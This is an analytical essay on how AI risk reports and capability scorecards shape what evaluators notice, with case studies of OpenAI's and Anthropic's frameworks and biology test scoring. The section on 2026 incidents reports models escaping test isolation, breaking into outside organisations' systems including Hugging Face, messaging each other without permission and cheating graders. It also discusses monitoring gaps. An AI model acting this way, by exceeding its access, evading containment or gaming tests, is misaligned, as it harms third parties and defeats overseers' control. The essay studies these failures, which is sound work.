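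The data supporting the proposal came from 19 sensors above a platform at Utrecht's main railway station and covered 5,628 boardings. Waiting passengers usually stand on both sides of a train door and leave a corridor for those getting off. The corridor was narrower when boarders made up a larger share of the people at the door. The groups on either side of a door were similar in size near the stairs, but farther away, the group on the side nearer the stairs was larger.

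These patterns show that the layout of a platform affects crowds, but not that a crowd is more than the sum of its members. If each passenger walks from the stairs and stops at the first convenient place, the near side of a distant door will fill up first. Dameski and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a case with unusually strong collective effects, and do not claim that studying individuals is useless.

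The proposal still matters for research on threshold reports, because an experiment on solitary readers would miss how discussion changes what people notice. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group might overlook a weak result when reading alone, then return to it because a colleague asks about it. If everyone discusses the same headline rating, the member might instead overlook a weak result they would have noticed alone.

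### A severity score for software flaws

The closest precedent for a postphenomenological study of threshold reports comes from cybersecurity. Salas-Guerra (2026), in *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts*, examines the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the field's dominant rating for software flaws. It scores each flaw from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how an attacker could reach it and how much damage an attack would do. Salas-Guerra argues that a 9.8 on an analyst's screen not only measures the danger but also makes some aspects of it prominent and some responses seem natural.

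The article makes three charges against CVSS:

- **It is static.** The score describes a flaw as it stands and does not project how the danger will develop. Analysts therefore meet each new flaw as a separate event and may not see risk building up.
- **It is blind to context.** A flaw has the same base score in a large bank and in a two-person company.
- **It is silent on fragility.** An organisation close to collapse and a robust one can have identical scores for the same flaw.

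Salas-Guerra concedes that CVSS includes optional measures for time and context, but says that organisations apply them inconsistently and that public discussion centres on the base score. The criticisms that CVSS is static and leaves out context are therefore mainly about how people use it, which is a fair subject for a theory of use. The criticism about fragility is weaker, because CVSS scores flaws in software and was never a measure of the organisations that run it.

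One could make similar complaints about capability levels. A rating describes one model at one point in time, and it is the same whether the customer is a school or a weapons laboratory. It also does not show how close the safeguards are to failing, which belongs in OpenAI's Safeguards Report.

As an alternative to CVSS, the article presents a model of Salas-Guerra's own design, the Contextual and Multimodal Threat Impact Index:

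CIIM(t+1) = [A · T(t) · V(t) · E(t)] / R(t) + α · P(t)

The result is a forecast for the next time step. *A* is the breadth of threats an organisation faces, *T* the current threat level, *V* vulnerability, *E* exposure and *R* resilience. *P* combines past incidents, current intelligence, users' behaviour and detected anomalies, and *α* sets its weight. If resilience halves, the first term doubles, and as resilience approaches zero the term grows without limit. Modellers often prevent this by adding a small number to the denominator. Salas-Guerra refuses to do so, because analysts should see that the organisation is nearing collapse. But small errors in *R* have very large effects when *R* is close to zero, so the warning depends on an accurate estimate of resilience.

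Software attached to the model then sorts the results into levels such as High and Critical. This part of the analysis is the closest to threshold reports. According to Salas-Guerra, an analyst who sees "Critical" faces a different kind of situation, with its own obligations and expected responses. The label amplifies severity and reduces the visibility of other facts, including the uncertainty of the classification and the distance to the next level.

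This is plausible, but the article contains no evidence that analysts react in this way. Salas-Guerra observed no analysts and acknowledges that the interpretation has not been validated against the experience of professionals who use the model. The choice of example is also a problem, because the three faults found in CVSS correspond closely to three features of Salas-Guerra's own model, which is forward-looking, includes context and divides by resilience. Rodighiero also analysed a display he had designed, but he watched people use it.

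### Three claims and their rivals

Splitting the theory into three claims makes it testable for threshold reports. Here, "format" means a report's categories, levels, order and layout, but not the company's rules about what staff must do at each level. If it included those rules, the format would influence action by definition.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
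| **Selection:** the format determines what evaluators examine | Testing starts or stops after a category appears or disappears, with no change in the known danger or in the required tests | Staff keep investigating dangers that have no category, and reviewers use the results |
| **Perception:** people with the same evidence notice different things in different formats | Readers who receive different formats at random raise different concerns | They raise the same concerns, or differ only because one version contains more information |
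| **Action:** the format steers what people do | A change of layout or label alters decisions while the evidence and rules stay the same | Decisions stay the same, or managers made them before they saw the report |

Each claim has alternative explanations that don't depend on philosophy of technology. People may simply be responding to information about a danger, following written rules or protecting the company's commercial interests.

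Written rules are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out for the selection claim. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025. If staff then tested it less, they may have just been following the new policy. Commercial incentives could produce the same pattern, because tests cost money and a company has little reason to pay for one that no customer or regulator requests. So could new evidence that the danger was smaller than the company had feared. Selection would have stronger support if staff dropped a test because the report had nowhere to put the result, even though the policy still allowed the test and staff still thought it useful. The "informational only" assessments in the GPT-6.2 card count against a strict version of the claim, since OpenAI ran and published tests that it did not tie to a level.

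The main alternative to the perception claim is that readers are simply responding to the information they receive, so a fair experiment has to give every reader the same facts. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *Impact Assessment Card*, which compared a short, visual card with a longer report that covered the same matters in more detail. They recruited 235 people: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each person read the card for one supermarket system and the report for another, then wrote an email for or against each system. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park.

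Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. Emails by compliance experts, the group most like internal reviewers, averaged 3.59 with the card and 2.31 with the report. The experts finished about two and a half minutes sooner with the card. Format clearly affected how well people used what they read. Whether it changed what they noticed is less clear, because the experts' average number of arguments rose only from 2.95 with the report to 3.26 with the card. The study's five measures did not include the verdict, so the result does not show that the card made anyone more or less likely to approve a system. One developer worried that such a simple card might be missing something, which suggests that a short format can prompt suspicion as well as trust.

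*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) studied how risk reports affect decisions. Its participants, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals, chose between two AI models for tasks such as subtitling. They then read about a past incident, read a risk report, and could change their choice. Each person did this once with the risk section of an ordinary model card (the document developers publish with a model) and once with a more structured report that ranked risks and suggested remedies.

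Developers and designers identified more risks with the structured report. Among developers, 82% changed their choice after reading it, compared with 76% after reading the ordinary card, a difference of about two people. Media professionals showed no such increase. The structured report also contained different information, so the study does not show how much of the effect came from the format and how much from the additional information.

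Written rules are again the main alternative explanation to the action claim. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's policy, under which a low, medium, high or critical rating informs decisions about safeguards and deployment. An employee who adds safeguards after reading "high" may be doing what the policy requires. Commercial incentives could also lead managers who want to release a model to press for a rating that permits it, in which case the format would record a decision they had already made.

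Choices that the rules leave open are a better test of a scorecard's influence. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group requested further testing more often when a borderline result appeared beside a coloured label than when the same result appeared in a paragraph, neither the rules nor the evidence would explain the difference.

### The missing study of evaluators

There appears to be no published experiment or ethnography (a study in which a researcher spends time among people and observes how they work) on the staff who evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is an ethnography of the wider AI safety community. Ahmed and colleagues observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions in 2024, but companies do not judge their models there.

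The gap is part of a wider pattern. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that, among 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025, about 1% studied people, while 93.8% used automated measurements. Outsiders also have difficulty entering the places where red teamers attack AI models to find their faults. This is partly why *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relies on interviews with 22 red teamers. *Organization Matters* (2025) also uses interviews, with red teamers from companies and universities.

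Interviews can show how people understand their work. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, spoke to 12 technical evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about reports of AI test results, and examined how the importance of each item varied with the reader's role. They built separate displays for research and policy readers. But interviews are a poor way to test the perception claim, because people cannot report what they overlooked.

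An experiment could avoid this problem by planting a fault. Researchers might give reviewers the evidence from a real evaluation, including a transcript like the one in which a stray software label revealed how many proteins to choose. Some reviewers would first see a table of levels, some a written argument, and some the test results with no levels. Everyone would have the same documents, rules and time, and would list their concerns before recommending a decision. The perception claim would gain support if reviewers who saw the table first found the fault less often, and the action claim would gain support if they also approved the release more often. Half the reviewers could work in committees, to test whether discussion corrects the effect or strengthens it. AI companies are best placed to run such a study because they have the full evidence and the people who normally judge it.

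## Which dangers get a row in the report

A danger with its own row in a threshold report has a definition, a set of tests and a level that readers will look for, while any other danger may be missed unless somebody thinks to raise it. If the selection claim is right, and a report's format determines what evaluators examine, the effect should appear first in the list of categories.

### How OpenAI chooses its categories

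Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests exist, or staff could build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The capability could plausibly lead to harm that meets OpenAI's definition of severe |
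| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm on that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People suffer the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it from following |

Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five. OpenAI measures these Tracked Categories at every release its framework covers, and prepares safeguards before a model crosses a threshold. A capability that fails a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm may become a Research Category. The 2025 framework has five of these:

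- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or performing differently on a safety test than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving or sabotaging the systems that oversee the model
- nuclear and radiological weapons

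OpenAI commits to studying the dangers in its Research Categories, developing tests for them and publishing summaries where it can. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results of periodic reviews. But these categories have no High or Critical threshold, so a model cannot receive a level in any of them.

The new list also split the "Model autonomy" row from GPT-4o's scorecard into AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. OpenAI tracks self-improvement but only researches the other two, because it considered their threat models too immature. Much of what the old row covered therefore no longer gets a risk level, which a reader comparing the two lists might miss.

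### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from both lists. It said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, which concern a specific definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle them through its public rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI safety researcher, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and did not cover all of the company's safety work.

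OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion had failed. It had already been rating persuasion, with GPT-4o at borderline medium and later models at medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, so measurement was probably not the main obstacle. Severity and speed seem more likely reasons. A model that slightly shifted opinions in millions of conversations might change the result of an election, but the harm would build up over months and the victims would be hard to count.

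Outside reaction was mixed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed commentary from the time, criticises much of the new document but accepts the removal of persuasion. Its reservation is about manipulation and deception, whereas OpenAI had concentrated on changes of opinion. An AI agent could talk an employee into revealing a password without changing the employee's political views. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people in this way, but long-range autonomy is a Research Category.

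Google DeepMind, by contrast, added manipulation to its framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit grades companies' safety practices. Two companies with similar products chose different lists of dangers, so the known facts about persuasion did not determine either list.

Commercial interest may explain why OpenAI removed the persuasion row. Persuasion was already at the highest level that allowed release under the 2024 rules, so removing it eliminated a possible obstacle. But OpenAI kept the row for biology and chemistry, and three months later treated ChatGPT agent as High in that category. This counts somewhat against the commercial explanation, though less than it would have under the old rules, because a High rating no longer prevented release.

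This gives little support to the selection claim, because OpenAI changed its policy first and then changed the report's format to match. The company also said it would keep studying its models' persuasive abilities, which it could do without a row in the report. It has published nothing to show whether staff dropped any test just because the report had no row for it.

### What the demand for measurement leaves out

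Requiring that a danger be measurable makes practical sense, because staff cannot use a threshold to decide when to add safeguards if nobody can test whether a model has crossed it. But the requirement makes a danger's inclusion depend partly on how good the available tests are, so a severe danger can be left out for lack of an adequate test.

OpenAI made nuclear weapons a Research Category partly because the expertise needed to build them is classified, so the company cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, which suggest the danger is smaller. A reader who finds no nuclear row in the report cannot tell whether it is missing mainly because OpenAI thought a model was unlikely to help someone build a weapon or because OpenAI could not find out.

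Dangers that nobody has yet described are harder still to measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of twelve companies' policies, found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The companies concentrated on categories they had defined in advance. The assessment covers only written commitments, so staff at some companies may search more widely than their policies require.

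The first version of OpenAI's framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", which the 2025 version dropped. According to the commentary on the new framework, this was a good change because the category never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. If that is correct, a row in the report is not enough to make staff look for a danger. They also need some idea of what to test and a reason to spend time on it.

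Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy divided the dangers differently, into four kinds of threat: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on for important work, and the automation of research in key fields. Sabotage had its own row, while OpenAI's nearest equivalents were Research Categories. Anthropic's list had no row for cybersecurity, one of OpenAI's three tracked dangers.

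Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the company's first cybersecurity tests to February 2025, when its policy marked cyber operations for further investigation but set no threshold for them. The first set had 40 challenges, and Anthropic added more tests as its models improved. By July 2026, there were 141,006 runs to review, counting only those in which the model could have reached the internet. This is strong evidence against a strict selection claim, because Anthropic built a large testing programme for a danger without a threshold.

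### Searching for one thing and missing another

A list of dangers also directs people's attention, and experiments in radiology show how much people can miss when they are told what to look for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five chest scans for nodules, small rounded spots in the lungs that may be cancer. Each scan was a stack of images that the radiologist could scroll through. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan.

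Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, though an eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. When the researchers showed them the image afterwards, they could all see the gorilla. Expertise may have helped a little, since none of 25 untrained people who did the same task noticed it.

In *The Invisible Breast Cancer*, Lauren Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether radiologists miss a gorilla in a scan simply because they are good at ignoring medically irrelevant things. They asked 50 radiologists to search for lung nodules, as in the gorilla study, but the last scan contained a breast tumour about nine centimetres across, and 66% missed it. In a follow-up, 30 radiologists looked for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the tumour.

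The comparison between the two searches bears closely on threshold reports because the task changed while the tumour stayed the same. Experts given a narrow task can evidently miss a relevant danger even while looking at the evidence for it. The effect may be weaker for people judging an AI model, who have days or weeks, work with text, and can talk to colleagues. Psychologists can also explain it by the limits of attention, without any philosophy of technology. Ihde's idea of sedimentation would add something if radiologists who had spent years on narrow searches kept missing tumours after being told to look more widely.

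A more recent study, *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), examined what happens when software supplies the list. It recruited 21 graduate students and researchers with some experience of AI. Each chose an AI product and diagrammed how they would assess its risks. They then used a tool that matched the product with past AI failures and offered imagined scenarios, possible remedies, and ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency. Afterwards they could revise the diagram. Before and after using the tool, they rated their plans on eleven qualities, including completeness, rigour and confidence.

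The ratings rose on all eleven. One participant who had begun with technical risks added ethical and governance concerns. Another replaced a simple list of risks with a procedure that included the tool's three ratings as a step, so this person's own method now divided up risk the way the tool does. That looks like the influence Ihde and Verbeek describe, although the participant may simply have adopted a useful idea.

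Participants found gaps in the tool as well. It originally compared products and incidents on eight features, such as the type of technology and the intended users. Participants asked about vulnerable groups, national laws and existing safeguards, and Tang and colleagues added 13 features in response. Some readers can evidently notice what a list leaves out, at least when a researcher invites them to criticise it.

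The study is weak evidence that the tool broadened anyone's attention. It had no control group, each person took part in a single session, and the participants judged their own plans. Many people would draw a better diagram on the second attempt after thinking about the product for more than an hour, even without the tool.

### When models under test entered real systems

In 2026, models under test broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. Companies were slow to notice, perhaps because their lists of dangers directed attention elsewhere. The companies' own accounts are detailed enough to check this, though the companies were responsible for the incidents they describe.

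The largest case involved ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's disclosure (2026), staff ran it without the programs that normally block high-risk activity in order to estimate the models' maximum ability in cyberattacks. In July, several models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers.

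OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the activity to tasks that may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the escaped models discussed with one another. The company's automatic grader checked whether an answer was correct but not whether the model had found it in the intended way. Most of the models involved had already obtained correct answers by cheating, which would have looked like skill to anyone who saw only their scores.

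Some staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. In late May, one internal team saw a model exchanging messages with others without permission, and models reaching the internet when they should not have. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident and fixed some of the weaknesses. The leaders of that response did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance, and testing resumed. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

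OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied them to these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have called in the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behaviour. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, their review covered only 7 to 13 July and so ended before OpenAI's own alert.

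After OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its old records, Anthropic began on 23 July and within a day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of information inside a fictional company's network. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that had built the tests, had left the connection open. The models entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time of its announcement, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

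The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was to investigate independently. In September, Anthropic reported that it had then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Misconfiguration explains how the models in these four incidents reached the internet, but it does not explain other cases. OpenAI's models broke through the isolation themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in a UK AI Security Institute test, after the testers had deliberately given it access. In July Anthropic considered its own cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted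 evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

Thin monitoring is the best-supported explanation for the late discovery. Both companies had records that revealed the conduct, but no person or program was reading them at the time. OpenAI also had an escalation problem, because one team saw the signs but the people who could have acted on them did not learn enough. A scorecard with different rows would not have fixed either fault. The main model in the Hugging Face case was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so nobody was preparing a public threshold report on it.

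OpenAI's list also covered the danger. In the cybersecurity row of its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model with long-range autonomy might bypass the isolation and monitoring around it, and so weaken the company's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI called for safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment". Someone might reasonably have read that phrase as excluding a test. If OpenAI's staff did, the gap was in a written rule, not in the layout of a report.

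The reports influenced the tests in another way. To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI wants to know the most that an attacker could get from it. Its framework therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings. After the incident, the company found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Evaluators had removed protections to answer the question in the report. The threshold system therefore affected what people did, but it did so through the rules for testing, which the selection claim deliberately sets aside.

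Anthropic's search is better evidence for a modest version of the claim. The January transcript had gone unexamined for seven months, and the April ones for about three. Once another company's accident had given staff something specific to look for, they found three cases in a day. This clearly resembles the second radiology experiment, except that the radiologists overlooked a tumour in a scan they were studying, whereas Anthropic has not suggested that anyone had read these transcripts closely and missed the break-ins.

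Before the incidents, Anthropic's checks on released models had given no warning of misconduct this serious. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one. The range of tests did limit what evaluators could discover in this case, though the simplest explanation for the gap is that nobody had thought of the situation.

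Anthropic has also published an account of conduct that its existing documents had not covered, without first adding a row for it to its system cards or Risk Reports. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude models submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around access restrictions and running commands through a basic software flaw. It rates these cases as much less severe than the earlier ones, with minimal effects. It is part of a planned series of separate reports on model behaviour, which will appear more often than the system cards and Risk Reports.

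### The same companies under different rows

Outsiders who grade AI companies also have to choose rows, and two recent assessments show how much that choice affects the result. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew. In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI assessed twelve companies on their published safety frameworks alone, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

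Anthropic came first in both, with a C+ in the index and 34% in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median in the framework assessment was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored only 54%. The two differ in tone partly because the SaferAI assessors compared young AI policies with industries that have managed accidents for decades, while the institute also gave credit for research, openness and performance on safety tests.

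A report's subject determines which companies it covers. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had published no safety framework, so an assessment of frameworks could not include them. The institute included both in its index and gave DeepSeek an F and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The index does not include Cohere, which ranked last of the twelve companies in the framework assessment.

Within the index, the order of the companies changes from one domain to another:

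| Company | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ | C |
| Meta | C- | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D- |

Meta ranks well above the two Chinese companies on safety frameworks but below them on current harms, where grades depend heavily on how models perform in safety tests. The top of the table is more stable. Removing existential safety, the domain with the worst results, would raise Anthropic's average by about a quarter of a grade point and leave the first three places unchanged, according to a calculation from the published letter grades.

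Some rows reflect the grader's own concerns. Two of the 37 indicators record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence. The institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe. Its domain for current harms largely misses psychosis associated with AI, the loss of independent thinking and the concentration of power. These resemble the slow and diffuse harms that OpenAI's criteria tend to exclude, even though the institute has no threshold to enforce.

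For the 2026 edition, the institute added a row for military use of AI and another for major safety incidents. Its reviewers then criticised the industry's move into military work, including what one called Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". The selection claim predicts this pattern, but the reviewers also had new facts. Several companies had dropped earlier bans on military applications, and the United States had used AI to choose targets in its war with Iran. To separate the two influences, the institute would have had to give some reviewers the same evidence without the military row.

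The incidents row does not cover the largest incident because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about a week after the first warning signs inside OpenAI and a month before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment for its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. The six indicators in that domain cover dangerous-capability evaluations, efforts to draw out a model's full ability, trials with human participants, independent review, outside testing and rewards for finding flaws. None concerns whether a company can contain a model while testing it. The nearest indicator, on monitoring and controlling models in internal use, is in the existential safety domain, where OpenAI received a D+.

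## How test results become a capability level

Biology had a row on GPT-4o's scorecard and still has one in OpenAI's reports, so evaluators are unlikely to forget it. The assessment of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how OpenAI turns evidence about a listed danger into a rating. OpenAI began with an idea of what stops untrained people from making a biological weapon and chose four written tests related to that obstacle. It then compared Astra's scores with experts' scores, corrected them for refusals, and counted the passes to arrive at a rating of High.

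Each step made some facts about the model easier to see and removed others. Ihde calls these effects amplification and reduction. The loss matters most if any of the removed facts would have changed the rating.

### From a worry about novices to four tests

The High threshold concerns novices who want to make a known weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so OpenAI proposes that one of the main obstacles is learning laboratory work, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain from practice rather than reading, such as recognising unhealthy cells by eye. Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis and says it also considered attempts to provoke misuse, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies.

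The four tests differ in what they ask of a model:

- **Virology troubleshooting** has 322 questions from SecureBio, which also tested Astra independently. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model must pick every true statement and no false one.
- **ProtocolQA Open-Ended** has 108 questions about commonly published laboratory procedures that contain a gross error. The model reads about the bad result and must explain how to fix the procedure.
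- **Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting** has 60 multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The answers should be obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure.
- **TroubleshootingBench** has 156 questions about procedures that scientists had used themselves. They altered several steps in any procedure that came from a publication, so that a model could not simply remember the answer.

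These results show whether Astra knows what an expert would suspect when an experiment goes wrong, but not whether a novice could act on that knowledge. In a real laboratory, the novice would have to notice the problem, describe it accurately, judge whether the advice was sound and then carry it out.

Astra's "High" rating also obscures the fact that none of the tests behind it is about chemical weapons. OpenAI rates biological and chemical dangers together, but it prioritizes biological tests because it considers the potential harm from biological threats greater, and it uses those tests as indicators for the whole category. Someone who reads only "High" beside "Biological and Chemical" could easily assume that OpenAI had measured both.

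The choice of obstacle also affects what counts as evidence. The tacit-knowledge questions cover all five stages that OpenAI distinguishes in creating a biological threat, but the other three tests deal with laboratory procedures. A model that was unusually good at helping someone raise money or avoid attention would score little higher on those three. Leaving these abilities out of them may be sensible, since they are harder to test and OpenAI thinks laboratory skill matters more. But the rating still depends on a theory of how attacks fail, and a reader who sees only the level cannot tell what that theory is.

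### Experts as the measuring stick

A score of 48% on TroubleshootingBench means little to someone who has never seen the questions, but it is striking next to an expert score of 36.4%. For three of the four tests, OpenAI's indicative threshold is the score of the 80th-percentile expert, who outscored about four-fifths of the group.

The expert groups were small. For the virology test, SecureBio recruited 36 virologists, whose average score was 22.1%. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as an estimate of the 80th percentile. Nineteen scientists took ProtocolQA and twelve took TroubleshootingBench. In a group of twelve, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so replacing one or two strong scientists could move the threshold by several points, and the reported 36.4% looks more precise than it is.

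For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI instead used a consensus score of 80%, based on the most common expert answer to each question. A group's most common answer is often better than a typical member's, so this threshold may be harder to reach than the other three, but a simple count of passes weights all four equally.

OpenAI also defines its threshold by whether a model would help novices, but tests whether the model outperforms experts. The reasoning is plausible, because a novice using a model that troubleshoots better than most experts has something like an expert adviser, but an adviser's knowledge is only part of the help a novice needs.

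### Counting refusals as correct answers

Astra declined some questions because OpenAI had trained it to avoid dangerous biology. Marking those refusals wrong would understate the model's capability, which an attacker might still reach by getting around the refusals. The refusal-adjusted score therefore counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score as marked | Refusals counted as correct | Refusals left out |
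|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | about 60% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | about 43% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | about 86% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | about 57% |
| **Tests above threshold** | | **2 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

OpenAI published the thresholds and the first two sets of scores. The last column follows from them. If *s* is the score as marked and *a* the adjusted score, then *a − s* is the share of questions that Astra refused, and its score on the rest is

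*s* / (1 − (*a − s*)).

Only the tacit-knowledge test has one score below the threshold and one above it. Both scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals on 60 questions. The 80% threshold requires 48 correct answers, so Astra would have needed 10 more from the 16 questions it refused. Random guessing among four choices would yield about four. But Astra answered about 86% of the other questions correctly, and at that rate it would have got nearly 14 of the 16. The refused questions may have been harder than the rest, but they would have had to be much harder to keep Astra below the threshold.

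The adjustment alone moves this test's score over the threshold, but a milder correction would have done the same. In Ihde's terms, the unadjusted score reduced Astra's knowledge by mixing it with unwillingness to answer, and the adjustment restored some of what was lost.

This scoring also distorts the results, because a model that refused every question would score 100% on all four tests, whatever it knew. The better a company trains its model to refuse, the more dangerous the model looks, and the less the score reflects its knowledge of biology. OpenAI reports that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes most of the very large jumps in scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

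Two other methods avoid this distortion. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its calculation, as in the last column of the table. That works well when a model refuses a few questions, but when it refuses many, the remaining ones may be unrepresentative. SecureBio notes that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its tests, so a corrected score can be based on as little as a tenth of a test.

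Evaluators can also give the questions to a helpful-only version of the model, as OpenAI did in its tests of the higher threshold, Critical. They then have actual answers instead of an assumption about the missing ones, although training a separate version may slightly change what the model can do. In a test on predicting which coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals, the helpful-only Astra scored 0.45 and the released one 0.42. On a protein test, the helpful-only version did slightly worse.

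In OpenAI's defense, the adjustment arguably misleads nobody who reads the assessment. OpenAI calls the result a "conservative upper bound on performance", reports both scores for each of the four tests, and explains the method just below the count of passes. A careful reader can undo the adjustment in a few minutes. The error also runs in the safer direction, because an inflated score leads to more protection. However, that protection may cause a model to refuse biologists' legitimate questions.

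The reply is less helpful to readers who are further from the evidence. Once "three out of four" has become "High", they can no longer tell from the rating that there were 16 refusals.

### From three passes to one word

OpenAI reports that scores on three of the four tests were above their thresholds, which matches the count after adjustment. It also notes that two of the three, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer get better scores, and that it may retire them. The virology test is therefore the only clear pass. The score on the fourth test, ProtocolQA, is clearly below its threshold even with every refusal counted as correct.

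That failure deserves more weight than it gets in a count. ProtocolQA covers commonly published procedures, and a novice seems more likely to start from one of those than from a scientist's private version. But the experts also did much better on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench, so Astra's advice could still help a beginner even though Astra scored below the experts on ProtocolQA.

OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra "precautionarily" as High, and added that laboratory studies might eventually change this. It gave no rule for how many tests a model has to pass. "Precautionarily" here means that OpenAI had not shown that Astra could give a novice meaningful help, but had found enough warning signs to act as if it could. Readers who see only the one-word rating can't tell whether the ability was demonstrated or the rating was a precaution.

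The adjustment clearly changed the stated reason for Astra's rating, but two passes instead of three would probably not have changed the rating itself. In July, OpenAI had rated the previous models, the GPT-5.6 family, High on the same four tests, also with three passes. GPT-5.4, an earlier model, had likewise reached the tacit-knowledge threshold only after adjustment, which raised its score from 65% to 83.8%. Lowering Astra's rating because it refused more questions would have made little sense.

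The count of "three out of four" also omits findings from SecureBio's separate tests of Astra. In one, a model must reproduce biological AI tools from published papers without help. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same six tasks. But on a written test called World-Class Bio, Astra scored 61.6%, below Sol's 67.6%. A reader of OpenAI's full account learns that Astra had improved at long, practical computer tasks while some of its written scores stayed the same or fell.

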